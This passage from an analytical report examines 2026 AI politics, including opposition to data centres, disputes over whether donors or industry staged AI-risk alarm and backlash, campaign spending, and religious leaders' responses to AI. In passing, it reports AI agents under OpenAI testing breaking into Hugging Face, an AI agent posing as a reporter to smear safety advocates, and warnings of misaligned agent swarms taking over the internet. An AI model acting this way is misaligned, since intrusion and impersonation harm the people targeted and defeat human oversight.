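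There was better evidence for the residents' own suspicions. Stein and colleagues measured conspiracy mentality with a questionnaire that asks whether many important things happen that the public never hears about. In Box Elder, that description fit the commissioners' meetings that spring, and at least one rancher who was selling land to the developer had signed a nondisclosure agreement. Fortune (2025) reported similar complaints in other Republican areas, where a consumer advocate cited secrecy agreements and closed-door negotiations as signs that the process excluded residents.

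The accusation probably made this distrust worse, though nobody seems to have measured its effect. A Box Elder woman at a rally outside the state capitol would not give the New Lines reporter her surname because she did not want people calling her a communist spy over the phone. Finlayson told On Point that the accusation had been frightening at first. Alliance for a Better Utah later used it to raise money, with a video that mocked it using a hammer and sickle.

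False accusations can also make true ones less believable. China did try to influence this debate, and a future attempt may be more skilful. If the FBI warns Williams's neighbours about a real foreign campaign, they will remember that the last man who alleged one on television had to retract the claim.

### Should AI safety organisations join in?

Local opposition to data centres appeals to organisations that want to slow the development of superintelligence, because companies need enormous numbers of computers to build it and a county can refuse to host them without waiting for Congress. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* found that 65% of Americans opposed a local data centre and warned that public support was becoming scarce. In Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026), 49% supported a moratorium on new data centres and 16% opposed it.

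People can oppose a nearby data centre without wanting less AI. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quotes a CNBC poll in which nearly 55% of Trump's MAGA supporters wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulations, and 27% preferred a pause. The same group opposed a data centre within ten miles of home by 40% to 29%. Many of them would presumably accept the data centre if it were built in another county, but moving it would not make AI safer. Larsen said that two data centres of similar size in another rural part of Utah had met much less resistance than Stratos.

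The fight over data centres has not so far made people more worried about AI in general. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition to a local data centre rose 12 points in four months, reaching 61% in the summer of 2026. Over the same period, the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%, and the share who expected AI to harm the country over the next ten years was statistically unchanged at 39%. Four months is a short time, and the survey ended before most people could have heard about the break-in at Hugging Face. But if campaigns against data centres were persuading people of the AI risk argument, the survey should have shown some sign of it.

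AI safety organisations mostly want procedures, such as testing, licensing and incident reports. But procedures got much less support in the Harwood and Sprigg Township votes than outright refusals got in other votes. This suggests a further difficulty, because people who turn out to block a building may not do the same for an inspection agency, especially a federal one.

AI safety organisations could also damage the residents' cause by joining it. Tim Douglas resented protesters from Salt Lake City, little more than an hour away, and would be unlikely to welcome organisers from San Francisco. Critics already allege that warnings about AI are secretly funded, and a grant from a safety organisation to a county campaign would give them a real payment to cite. If the organisation hid the grant, the charge of astroturfing would be fair. Democrats attacked Republicans over data centres in many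 of their 2026 advertisements, so a group that joined the fight that autumn risked looking like part of the Democratic campaign.

Safety organisations would do better to support demands that residents already make for their own reasons. They could press for developers to publish their plans before a vote, for a ban on secrecy agreements with local officials, and for hearings where people can speak. These demands fit the organisations' complaint that AI companies make dangerous decisions first and explain them afterwards. The organisations could also offer technical help and be open about who is paying for it. If a developer came to his county, Wade might well accept help from an engineer who could check its figures on water and power. He might even ask what else worried the engineer about AI, though he might not agree with the answer.

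## The warnings of September 2026 and the claim of a coordinated campaign

In May 2026, investors and officials began accusing opponents of data centres of working for China. That September, conservative commentators made a similar accusation against people who warn about AI itself, claiming that wealthy donors had staged a sudden wave of alarm. Critics of the industry replied that AI companies had staged the backlash. Donors and companies do spend heavily to influence opinion about AI, but it is much harder to show that their money produced the alarm or the backlash.

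### The resignation and the response

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies endorsed finding ways to slow the most advanced AI development. Few people outside the industry noticed, judging by the Engagious focus groups that summer.

That changed on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. By 25 September his thread had 173 million views, according to Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*

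Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. He also judged the risk from current models to be low, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that CBS, the BBC and the Guardian covered his warning.

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned mainly about losing control of AI. He argued that within a year, a swarm of agents more capable than those that attacked Hugging Face, and about as badly misaligned, could take over the whole internet and cause a financial catastrophe. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed slowing down.

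The Trump administration attacked the people giving the warnings. Trump posted that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX", and a Pentagon account called for "Americanism, not effective altruism". Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, quotes a senior defence official who called the effective altruism movement's ideology "dangerous". The movement is an easy target for a Republican government because about 70% of its members lean left and most are young, white and male.

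### Religious and conservative outlets

Several religious outlets reported the warnings without asking who was behind them. Christian Heritage News' *'Gambling with Our Lives'* (2026) reposted a report by the evangelical broadcaster CBN, which said the heads of three rival companies agreed the industry was moving too fast. Writing for the Catholic agency OSV News, Gina Christian (*Experts*, 2026) found two Catholic AI specialists who thought the calls for a slowdown were worth heeding. The Christian Post's *AI is arriving at the most dangerous possible moment* (2026) was more concerned with the state of the world, describing AI as a "force multiplier" for an international system already under strain.

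Russell Moore's *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth* (Christianity Today, 2026) argued that unlikeable executives could still be right. Moore asked why nobody seemed to care that these executives considered their systems almost beyond human control. The argument suits distrustful readers because they can accept it without thinking any better of the executives. Moore came to the subject early, as head of the Southern Baptists' ethics commission when it issued its principles on AI in 2019. But many evangelicals who voted for Trump may distrust him because he is a well-known evangelical critic of Trump.

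In Britain, Evangelicals Now's *AI takeover* asked five Christian scientists and ministers about the warnings and found them divided. Gavin Merrifield, who heads Christians in Science, was cynical about a "'caution' bandwagon" that AI companies had launched just as their investments and proposed share prices looked shaky. John Wyatt thought talk of extinction was overblown but had little doubt that AI agents could do catastrophic damage to computer systems, especially in the hands of evil people. David Watts, a biophysicist, called the belief that superintelligence is inevitable a myth based on a materialist worldview. If superintelligent robots did appear, he expected them to split into factions and fight one another.

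The other two, David Wilkinson and Mike Jackson, compared AI to the Tower of Babel, as Bryan Smith and Pope Leo do. All five opposed rejecting AI outright. They are well-informed people whom a reporter chose to call, and ordinary British churchgoers may think quite differently.

Merrifield's suspicion is plausible, but warning that the product might take over the internet was a poor way to calm investors if they were nervous. Forlini reports that the Trump administration feared a slowdown would hurt AI shares. Still, a leading company could gain from rules that held back its rivals.

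In *What's Behind the Current Anti-AI Propaganda Campaign?*, published three days after the resignation, David Strom (2026) of the conservative site HotAir wrote that Coxon had said nothing new. He wondered why Coxon had become international news when Altman's similar statements had attracted only modest interest. Despite his headline, Strom did not dismiss the danger. He wrote that neither he nor anyone else knew whether AI was an existential threat, and that the warnings were "not idle".

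### The claim that donors staged the alarm

Strom had noticed some things that needed explaining. Coxon had almost no followers, yet his posts went viral within minutes, the heads of AI companies reposted them, and The Wall Street Journal had the story before he posted. This would make sense if he had told a reporter in advance, as people who resign in protest often do.

Strom also shared a thread by Sayer Ji, who founded an alternative-health website. Ji linked Coxon to a fellowship at Newspeak House, which trains "political technologists", and pointed out that its funders include the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund. He connected that fund to the political operation of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur who went to prison for fraud. Each link may be accurate, but the same method would connect Bankman-Fried to almost anyone who has taken a grant from an effective altruist,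 including malaria researchers.

Ben Goertzel, a researcher who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI, gives a more careful account in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He at first took the story more or less at face value. He now thinks Coxon had long belonged to an organised movement that fears AI, joined the companies anyway, and went public with that movement's help. He calls this media manipulation, but accepts that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt".

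Goertzel's account counts against the idea that somebody paid Coxon to say he was afraid. According to Goertzel, Coxon held these views before he worked at either company, and he left two months before his shares in Anthropic vested, which would have cost him money.

The most specific allegation came from the technology publication Pirate Wires, in a text that SmokingJoe (2026) copied to the conservative forum Free Republic as *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*. According to this copy, Coxon had insisted that he wasn't working with any outside organisation, but unnamed sources told Pirate Wires that DEY., a public relations firm with many prominent AI safety clients, was booking his interviews. One source said the firm had also booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, a well-known campaigner on AI risk, to coincide with Coxon's announcement.

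If the sources are right, Coxon misled people about the help he had, and some of the publicity was planned. A reporter could fairly pursue both points, but they would not mean that the firm or its clients arranged his resignation.

Others saw the episode as part of a larger story. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), an investigation for the conservative Stanford Review, alleges that a network of philanthropies, political committees and advocacy groups made a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a slowdown.

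Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compares AI safety experts to the researchers who studied disinformation on social media, whom it calls a "censorship industry". Its evidence includes one researcher's move from one field to the other. It also criticises METR, which tests AI systems and investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, for its chief executive's advocacy of open borders and its work with the largely government-funded RAND Corporation.

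A reader who already believed that experts had used "safety" as an excuse to censor conservatives would find this argument easy to follow, because AI safety would look like another example. The chief executive's views on immigration are irrelevant to whether METR tests AI systems well, but a suspicious conservative would take them as a sign of which side METR is on.

Critics can object to the AI safety movement without alleging a plot. In Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), the libertarian writer Matthew Petti argues that fear of superintelligence is leading to decisions that make AI less transparent and concentrate it in fewer hands. His argument does not depend on campaigners being insincere or their grants being secret.

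People who worry about AI do coordinate, and fairly openly. In April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer described a gathering in the San Francisco Bay Area on how to spread the message that rogue AI could wipe out humanity. Jeffrey Ladish, who had left Anthropic in 2022, joined a panel there on how to talk to regular people about catastrophe. Anyone can cite the article as evidence that the movement plans its publicity.

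### The claim that the industry staged the backlash

Tyler Johnston made the opposite case in the newsletter Model Republic. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and identify dozens of accounts criticising people who warn about AI. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, and arguing that existing liability laws make regulation unnecessary. Versions of these arguments had long existed, but each became much more frequent immediately after Coxon resigned.

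Johnston found that many of the most vocal accounts had ties to the White House, the AI industry or its political groups. They included Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict AI regulation, and Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that helps fund it. He concluded that the backlash was largely a concerted campaign.

Johnston's evidence supports a weaker conclusion. He looked for accounts attacking AI safety and then asked who ran them, so he could not measure what share of all sceptics had ties to the industry. A similar search for posts praising Coxon would presumably find plenty from people paid by safety donors. The timing isn't conclusive either, because a thread with 173 million views was bound to provoke a burst of criticism whether or not anyone organised it. People with the same interests can also say the same things in the same week without being told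 to.

Johnston acknowledges that the groups warning about AI are themselves numerous and well funded, and that powerful interest groups deserve scepticism. He also names active critics with no known ties to the industry, including Mike Adams, who calls himself the Health Ranger, and Jim Stewartson, a left-wing commentator who regards safety fears as industry hype. Johnston himself has an interest, since he works for the Midas Project, which Obsolete describes as an industry watchdog.

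There is better evidence that people have hidden payments or identities to influence debates about AI, though most of it concerns other subjects:

- Obsolete describes marketing agencies offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video. The videos were to present China's progress in AI as a threat, on behalf of Build American AI, a non-profit linked to Leading the Future.
- According to Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, more than 80 influencers were probably paid to promote articles that mostly favoured the industry, some of them attacking "AI doomers". Most of the posts did not mention payment, but one was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI.
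- Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* traces a network of fake accounts to an Israeli influence operation. The accounts defended the head of the chip company Nvidia and attacked limits on chip exports.
- In February 2026, a reporter called Michael Chen emailed the campaign group PauseAI about "escalating anti-AI radicalism". PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* explains that he was an AI agent. He wrote for The Wire by Acutus, a site that had published 94 articles without naming an editor or owner, according to *The Influence Machine*.

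If these reports are accurate, the first two cases are astroturfing. They make a hidden campaign in September more believable but do not show that one took place. Some details are also uncertain. PauseAI, which wants companies like OpenAI to stop developing more powerful AI, writes that the ownership of Acutus "appears" to lead back to OpenAI.

### What each side spends

The best figures cover election spending by super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts but must name their donors. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, counts $72.3 million in spending by AI-focused super PACs by 6 November 2026. Groups that oppose strict regulation spent $27.9 million, and groups that favour safety rules or campaign against the power of AI companies spent $44.4 million. Safety campaigners therefore can't present themselves as the side with less money, at least in that election.

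Leading the Future's donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million together. *The Influence Machine* puts the group's total contributions and commitments at more than $140 million. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the group received no new donations in the third quarter and that Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI staff objected.

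Anthropic backs Public First, a group that favours AI safety rules. That October, Public First gave $3 million to a super PAC supporting the Californian politician Scott Wiener. Another safety group, Tomorrow Together, announced $4 million in spending and attacked Republicans over AI in close races. These moves may have been good electoral tactics, but they also give Republicans a reason to see AI safety as a Democratic cause.

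The companies are also divided. Altman endorsed a slowdown, while OpenAI's president had helped to pay for a campaign against regulation. Anyone who claims that "the AI companies" staged the alarm has to explain why some of their leaders were funding opposition to regulation.

Philanthropy is harder to measure. The largest donor to AI safety is probably Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz funds. A report by the conservative Bull Moose Project put spending by a network of donors around it at $5.9 billion. It also counted more than $611 million in donations to candidates (nearly all Democrats), non-profits that hide their donors, and AI safety groups. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the New York Post's use of these figures deceptive. Coefficient Giving also pays for malaria prevention and better treatment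 of farm animals, so the network's total spending is a poor measure of its spending on AI, and even the smaller figure combines gifts to politicians with grants to researchers.

Some of this money reaches conservative states. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* covers bills in Nebraska, Utah and Tennessee, but quotes the view that there is "nothing inherently wrong" with a conservative group taking liberal money. Wade, the Nebraska rancher, would probably want to know who paid for the campaign behind his state's bill, but he could still read the bill and decide he liked it.

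### Scrutiny and conspiracy narrative

Three kinds of claim appear in these arguments, often in the same paragraph, and each needs different evidence.

A documented interest exists when a record such as a campaign filing, a grant list or a contract shows that somebody stands to gain, or pays someone who does. An inference about motive is the further claim that this interest explains why a person spoke. To support it, a critic needs some sign that the person would otherwise have said something different, such as a sudden change of view after a grant. An allegation of a plot is the claim that particular people secretly arranged the events, and it is a conspiracy narrative unless there is evidence of the arrangement itself, such as messages, payments or a witness willing to be named.

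Here is how the two accusations look when separated in this way:

| | Donors staged the alarm | The industry staged the backlash |
|---|---|---|
| Documented interest | Effective altruists and Anthropic fund groups that want AI regulation | Investors and OpenAI's president fund groups that oppose strict regulation |
| Inference about motive | Coxon timed his resignation to help a movement he belonged to | Commentators attacked effective altruists to prevent new laws |
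| Unsupported plot | Donors planned the resignation and directed the press coverage | Companies directed most of the September attacks |

The evidence for these inferences is mixed. Goertzel gives some reasons to think Coxon's timing was deliberate, and a man who believes AI could kill everyone would naturally want an audience. Johnston can point to critics with money at stake, but many of them opposed regulation long before September, and some surely believe what they say.

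The evidence about the public relations firm would become much stronger if a source spoke on the record or a contract came to light. Even then, proof that a firm booked his interviews would support only a claim about publicity. Showing that donors invented the danger would take much more evidence.

Either side can easily make a case from guilt by association. Peter Thiel co-founded the Stanford Review, and the founder of Pirate Wires has worked for Thiel's venture capital firm. Someone using Ji's method could present the attacks on Coxon as Thiel's revenge on the "legionnaires" of the Antichrist. There is no good evidence for that story, and people who find it appealing should be slower to ridicule the one about Bankman-Fried.

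None of these claims settles whether the warnings are true. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face regardless of who booked Coxon's interviews. If donors had paid for everything he wrote, listeners would have a good reason to check his claims, but they couldn't conclude from the funding alone that the claims were false.

### Whether disclosure helps

Ji's thread relied on funders that Newspeak House had made public. An organisation that names its donors can expect hostile readers to search the list for material. Someone who already believes in a plot may see each new name as further proof.

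Concealment seems worse, though. If Coxon had announced that a public relations firm was handling his interviews, Pirate Wires would have had little to reveal. An undisclosed arrangement lets critics suggest that everything else is hidden too. Disclosure also helps refute false accusations, as tax documents did for Alliance for a Better Utah.

Safety groups have no clear advantage on donor transparency. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* points out that Leading the Future names all its donors, although it also funds Build American AI, which almost certainly has undisclosed donors. On the safety side, Public First uses a non-profit that need not name its donors. Transformer is broadly sympathetic to AI safety, which makes its criticism more convincing. Campaigners who accuse AI companies of secrecy will find it hard to defend anonymous donations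 to their own side.

How people react to a warning about AI probably depends on when they learn who funded it. Researchers could test this by showing the same warning to three groups. One would learn nothing about the funding, one would hear about it from the speaker at the start, and one would hear about it from an opponent afterwards. The result might differ between Loretta's church and Wade's county, so the sample would need enough people from both.

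### How far the claims have spread

Pollsters do not seem to have asked Americans whether they believe donors staged the warnings or companies staged the backlash. Johnston's study comes closest to a media analysis, but it counts posts from accounts he selected, and few people who post about AI on X resemble the average churchgoer or farmer.

National polls show that the accusations did not stop people from worrying. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in mid-September that most Americans worried about AI acting on its own to harm people, and wanted to slow its development without stopping it. In early October, 64% thought AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Opposition to AI seemed to Forlini to have grown since the administration began attacking effective altruism, but the alarming news could easily account for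 that.

The September Quinnipiac University Poll found that 73% of Americans were concerned about human survival and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. At least 47% must therefore have given both answers. They took the danger seriously despite distrusting some of the most prominent people warning of it, which is roughly the position Russell Moore recommended.

In the same poll, 30% wanted AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. But the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their own lives was 53%, little changed since March. The events of September may have affected people's views of catastrophic risk more than their views of everyday AI, such as chatbots.

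National averages could hide growing suspicion among the people most likely to see these stories. *Laudato Si'* may have made some conservatives less worried about the climate. If the attacks on effective altruists similarly make conservatives less worried about AI, the effect should appear first among Republicans who follow politics closely, and only later, if at all, among people like Wade, who heard about Coxon from a neighbour.

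## Muslim, Jewish, Latter-day Saint, Hindu and African church responses

The argument over who paid for the warnings of September 2026 was mostly American, but a similar question applies to the religious meetings on AI that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) helped to organise in Nigeria, Kenya, India and Utah. These meetings are some of the best evidence of what leaders outside mainstream American Protestantism and Catholicism want done about AI. But speakers who called for limits on superintelligence may have been speaking for their communities or repeating what they had just heard from the organisers.

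### Surveys outside the United States

Religious people are not consistently warier of AI than others. *God or the Machine?* (2026) reports that in a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans, more religious people were more anxious about AI. A second study, of 411 religious Americans, also linked religiosity to negative attitudes toward AI, which an aversion to "playing God" may partly explain. But in *How sociodemographic factors relate to trust in artificial intelligence among students*, a study in Poland and the United Kingdom, more religious students expressed more trust in AI.

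Comparisons between faiths are even less reliable. *My Boss the Computer* (Mantello, Ho and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2020 survey of 1,015 students from 48 countries at a Japanese university. The questions covered AI managers, meaning software that screens job applicants and monitors employees, sometimes by reading emotions from faces and voices. Muslim students were the most concerned, and greater religiosity went with more worry among Muslims and Buddhists but not clearly among Christians. The coefficient was −0.16 for Muslims and −0.10 for Christians, each with an uncertainty of about 0.1, so the study barely separates the two. The survey also predates ChatGPT by two years, and worry about AI managers does not necessarily imply worry about superintelligence.

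The World Values Survey has much better data. It asks whether AI is good or bad for humanity, and Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, analysed provisional answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries. They sorted respondents into eleven groups by their values and social position, ignoring their opinions of AI, and only then compared those opinions. Six of the groups show how little religion predicts:

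| Group | Think AI is good for humanity |
|---|---|
| Secular, liberal in private life, low confidence in institutions | 62% |
| Religious, traditional, active in associations | 61% |
| Religious mainstream | 61% |
| Religious, strict on personal morality, poorer | 60% |
| Secular, liberal and cosmopolitan | 54% |
| Religious, traditional on family but not authoritarian | 49% |

Differences between the eleven groups accounted for only 0.7% of the variation in opinion. The group most favourable to AI had unusually low confidence in institutions, which counts against the idea that distrust turns people against AI. Within that group, however, people with more confidence in institutions liked AI more, which fits the idea.

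In four mostly Muslim countries (Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco), 66% of people who had heard of AI viewed it favourably, compared with 61% in a group of ten mostly secular countries that includes Sweden, Japan and the United States. A larger share of people in the Muslim countries had not heard of AI. Counting everyone who had not heard of it would reduce the favourable shares to roughly 54% in the Muslim countries and 57% in the secular ones.

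National politics, rather than faith, may also explain some of the optimism about AI in devout countries. Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, used surveys from 47 countries and found that political regime accounts for part of the greater acceptance of AI in emerging economies.

None of these surveys asked whether people could lose control of AI. GZERO Media (2026) reports that in a June 2026 poll of 18,000 people in 15 countries by the research firm Public First, many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control" as a major source of anxiety. Nigerians were the most optimistic about AI's effect on society, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil, while Americans and Canadians were the most pessimistic. GZERO Media gives no results by religion.

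### Nigeria and the fear of foreign AI

Nigeria's religious leaders sound more worried than the Nigerians in that poll. In November 2024, leaders of the Christian Council of Nigeria and of Jama'atu Nasril Islam, a Muslim umbrella body, met in Abuja with FLI's support. Their communiqué, which the Nigerian Tribune summarised, was still fairly calm. In it, they described AI as "value-neutral", a view Pope Leo rejects, and complained that religious leaders had too little say in policy. They asked more for a share of AI's benefits than for protection from it, requesting training, reskilling and government resources, including materials for computerised school exams.

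By July 2025 the two bodies had formed a coalition with a stronger demand. The Nigerian Tribune's *JNI, CCN seek involvement of religious bodies for AI development in Nigeria* reports that the coalition wanted to prohibit "uncontrollable Artificial General Intelligence" that would disempower workers, undermine relationships or decrease human agency. The coalition also warned against AI becoming an idol. The newspaper names FLI as a party to the statement along with the two Nigerian bodies, and "uncontrollable" is FLI's usual word. However, the harms listed in the demand do not include extinction and are ones a pastor or imam might see in his own town.

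Since then the coalition has talked more about who makes AI. At a symposium in March 2026, Bishop Evans Onyemara of the Christian Council said Nigerians could build AI that met their own needs "rather than allowing every foreign technology to dominate our space", according to allAfrica's *Faith Leaders Demand Strict Ai Laws to Protect Human Dignity*. Yusuf Ahmad Bida of Jama'atu Nasril Islam was more concerned about deception, and told the audience that people answer to God for what they do with technology. At another FLI-supported meeting, the engineer Godwin Faruna warned that AI systems that support few local languages could bring "digital colonisation", according to Auta's *Religious leaders seek inclusion in Nigeria’s AI policy, demand ethical safeguards*.

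That phrase means more in a former British colony than it would in Ohio. American populists complain that a few billionaires own AI, but those billionaires are at least subject to American law, whereas a Nigerian voter has no influence over a company in San Francisco. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) suggests that the preference for national control is widespread, since people in the 25 countries it covers tended to trust their own country to regulate AI.

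Fear of dependence on foreign AI could help or hinder campaigners. Someone with this fear might support a treaty that stops American and Chinese companies from building superintelligence. They might also want Nigeria to build powerful AI of its own, or resent a treaty that preserves the lead of countries already ahead.

Religious leaders also complain that the government left them out of Nigeria's 2024 AI strategy, as Radio Nigeria's *Religious Coalition Calls for Ethical AI Governance, Inclusion in Nigeria’s Policy Framework* reports. They want a role in making AI policy, which is reasonable given how influential churches and mosques are in Nigeria, but it would also increase their power. Nobody seems to have asked ordinary Nigerian worshippers whether they share their leaders' concerns.

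### African bishops in Nairobi

In July 2025 the All Africa Conference of Churches (AACC) and FLI brought 25 church leaders to Nairobi for two days. The AACC's own report, *AACC and Future of Life Institute host faith leaders to a consultation*, attributes the warning about artificial general intelligence to William Jones of FLI, who listed concentrated power, catastrophic events, loss of human agency and threats to religious leaders. The AACC's president, Lydia Neshangwe, spoke about seeking divine wisdom and about Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become fully human through their relationships with others.

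The African speakers mostly described losses of that kind. The World Council of Churches' *African church leaders explore artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes Lesmore Gibson Ezekiel, the conference's director of programmes, who was sad that many young people were turning to AI for emotional therapy. Humphrey Muchuma, who runs an AI organisation, feared that AI could wipe out cultural and religious identity and deepen poverty by destroying jobs.

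The participants agreed to set up a permanent working group, teach about AI in seminaries, write policy briefs for governments and the African Union, and draw up an African-centred ethical framework. The World Council's report does not mention a call to ban superintelligence. The bishops had listened to FLI's warning, but their plans for education and advocacy would suit many other concerns just as well.

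### The right to refuse

Yaqub Chaudhary, a Muslim scholar who has worked at Cambridge, argued in a 2024 essay published by the Future of Life Institute that a good Islamic future preserves "the option to say no" to AI in infrastructure, products, services and institutions. He wanted both individuals and whole communities to be able to live without AI.

An individual's right to refuse AI means little if every bank and hospital requires it, so somebody would have to keep an alternative running. Nobody can personally opt out of a catastrophe, so a society that wanted to refuse superintelligence would have to stop everyone from building it, including people in other countries. Chaudhary's principle can therefore lead to FLI's conclusion, although someone could equally use it to defend a village that wants to keep its paper records. In the United States, the nearest equivalent to that village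 is probably a county that bans data centres.

Neither Chaudhary nor any single office speaks for Muslims in general. In *AI Innovation and Human Dignity*, a draft paper for an interfaith forum, Richardson (2026) presents Chaudhary's view alongside that of the journalist Mayssoun Olabi, who thinks the moral question is whether people use AI appropriately. Olabi still warns against relying on AI for religious rulings, because it lacks deep scholarship and experience of people's lives.

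Strictly Orthodox Jews, known as Haredim, have gone much further in refusing AI, with no reported help from FLI. They defer to senior rabbis on many matters that other people decide for themselves. In June 2023, 25 Haredi rabbis banned chatbots because they might produce heresy, according to Sapir. On 4 January 2026, leaders of four Hasidic dynasties and more than a dozen religious academies met in Lakewood, New Jersey, and planned a communal fast against AI.

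For *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?*, Keene interviewed three people who were there. The rabbis worried that text-message services now bring AI to the basic phones that Haredim use to avoid the internet. They also feared that people who get used to an agreeable chatbot will be unable to cope with friction at home. Their most distinctive objection was that working through a sacred text is holy in itself, so a machine that supplies the answer takes away the purpose of studying. A more capable and perfectly obedient AI would make this problem worse.

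The Gur Hasidic dynasty followed in February. Its rabbis called AI "the evil inclination of our generation", according to Israel National News' *Gur Hasidim prohibit use of artificial intelligence* (2026). They banned all conversation with AI, even for work, but allowed supervised use of tools that only produce an output such as a picture. In May, Aaron Teitelbaum, leader of one branch of the Satmar Hasidim, said people who use AI were "descending directly into hell" (Tikvah, 2026).

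Many followers of rabbis who oppose AI use it anyway. Spiriton (2026), in *The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend*, interviewed a man from a conservative Haredi community in Israel who said that "everyone" there consults ChatGPT. He was surely exaggerating, but a rabbi who vehemently opposes AI also told her that his own daughters use it at work. At a computer centre in the Haredi city of Bnei Brak, it took only a few minutes to get a filtered chatbot to discuss forbidden subjects. The Lakewood rabbis have faced this problem before. In 2012, Haredi leaders wanted a total ban on the internet but settled for filters.

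Few American pastors have as much authority over their members as these rabbis, so campaigners should not expect a sermon to change how a congregation uses AI. The rulings also include very few demands on governments or AI companies, so a community could follow them fully and be no safer from a superintelligence that someone else built.

Other Jewish leaders are closer to the American mainstream. Joseph Potasnik of the New York Board of Rabbis compared AI to the forbidden tree in Eden and warned against "knowledge without guardrails", according to Jewish Insider's *As AI reshapes society, Jewish leaders grapple with what comes next* (2026). David Zvi Kalman, who studies Judaism and technology, thinks the most useful Jewish contribution may come from practice. Jews who observe the Sabbath already agree as communities to put some technologies aside for a day each week, a more modest refusal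 than a ban.

### Latter-day Saints in Salt Lake City

The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints has a clear hierarchy, so a speech by one of its apostles is better evidence of an official position than a statement from a single Muslim or Jewish scholar. In November 2025, Elder Gerrit W. Gong, an apostle, addressed an AI conference at the church's offices in Salt Lake City. FLI supported the initiative behind the conference, which had 873 attendees according to the event page. Faith Matters' *Organized Intelligence* lists the questions for discussion, including the most pressing risks of advanced AI and the loss of human agency.

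Gong mentioned superintelligence mainly to make a theological point. Even if people achieve it, he said, "God is God" and AI cannot be God. Deseret News (2025) reports that he then set limits on the church's use of AI. The church will not use AI images of God or Jesus or clone its leaders' voices, and it asks speakers at its general conference not to draft their talks with AI. He also said AI has much to contribute and that every department at headquarters is exploring how to use it.

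Gong mainly asks AI companies to make their systems portray religions accurately. At the Athens summit in May 2026, he urged religious leaders and technologists to give AI a moral compass, according to The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints' *With a Moral Compass AI Could Offer the Gift of Possibility* (2026). FLI was able to help put loss of control on the programme in Salt Lake City, but evidently could not persuade Gong to ask for a halt.

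Even in this church, members don't always adopt their leaders' views. At the conference, Matthew Miles and Peter Cardon presented survey results that divided Latter-day Saints into keen users, people who keep AI apart from their faith, and sceptics. Depending on the group, 48% to 80% thought it was appropriate to use AI to prepare a talk or lesson, which Gong says is best done without it. At least three-quarters of each group worried about inaccurate information. Deseret News does not give the number of respondents or report any question about catastrophe.

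### Politicians and AI researchers in Haridwar

The meeting in Haridwar, a holy city in northern India, provides the least evidence of what believers think. The All World Gayatri Pariwar, a Hindu spiritual movement, hosted it with FLI at the movement's university in September 2025. The movement's account, *Pre Summit Event AI Impact Summit 2026 Dev Sanskriti Vishwavidyalya*, lists speakers including the Speaker of India's lower house, a state governor, a chief minister, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Very few of the listed speakers are religious teachers.

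Om Birla, the Speaker of India's Lok Sabha, said that AI must not become "a tool to control human beings", the Daily Excelsior reports. AI safety researchers could agree with that, but so could people worried only about surveillance. The hosts also hoped to use AI to spread India's ancient wisdom, which depends on the technology succeeding. Hindus have no central authority that could endorse or reject either idea.

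Better evidence on Hindu views is hard to find. Richardson's section on Hindu concerns consists of the declaration from India's 2026 AI summit, whose themes include economic growth and wider access to AI. The declaration is weak evidence of Hindu views because it is a government document from a country with large Muslim, Christian and Sikh minorities. The World Values Survey data that Flanders and Nungsari analysed do not include India, so it is unclear even whether devout Hindus are warier of AI than other Indians.

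### Religious meetings without FLI

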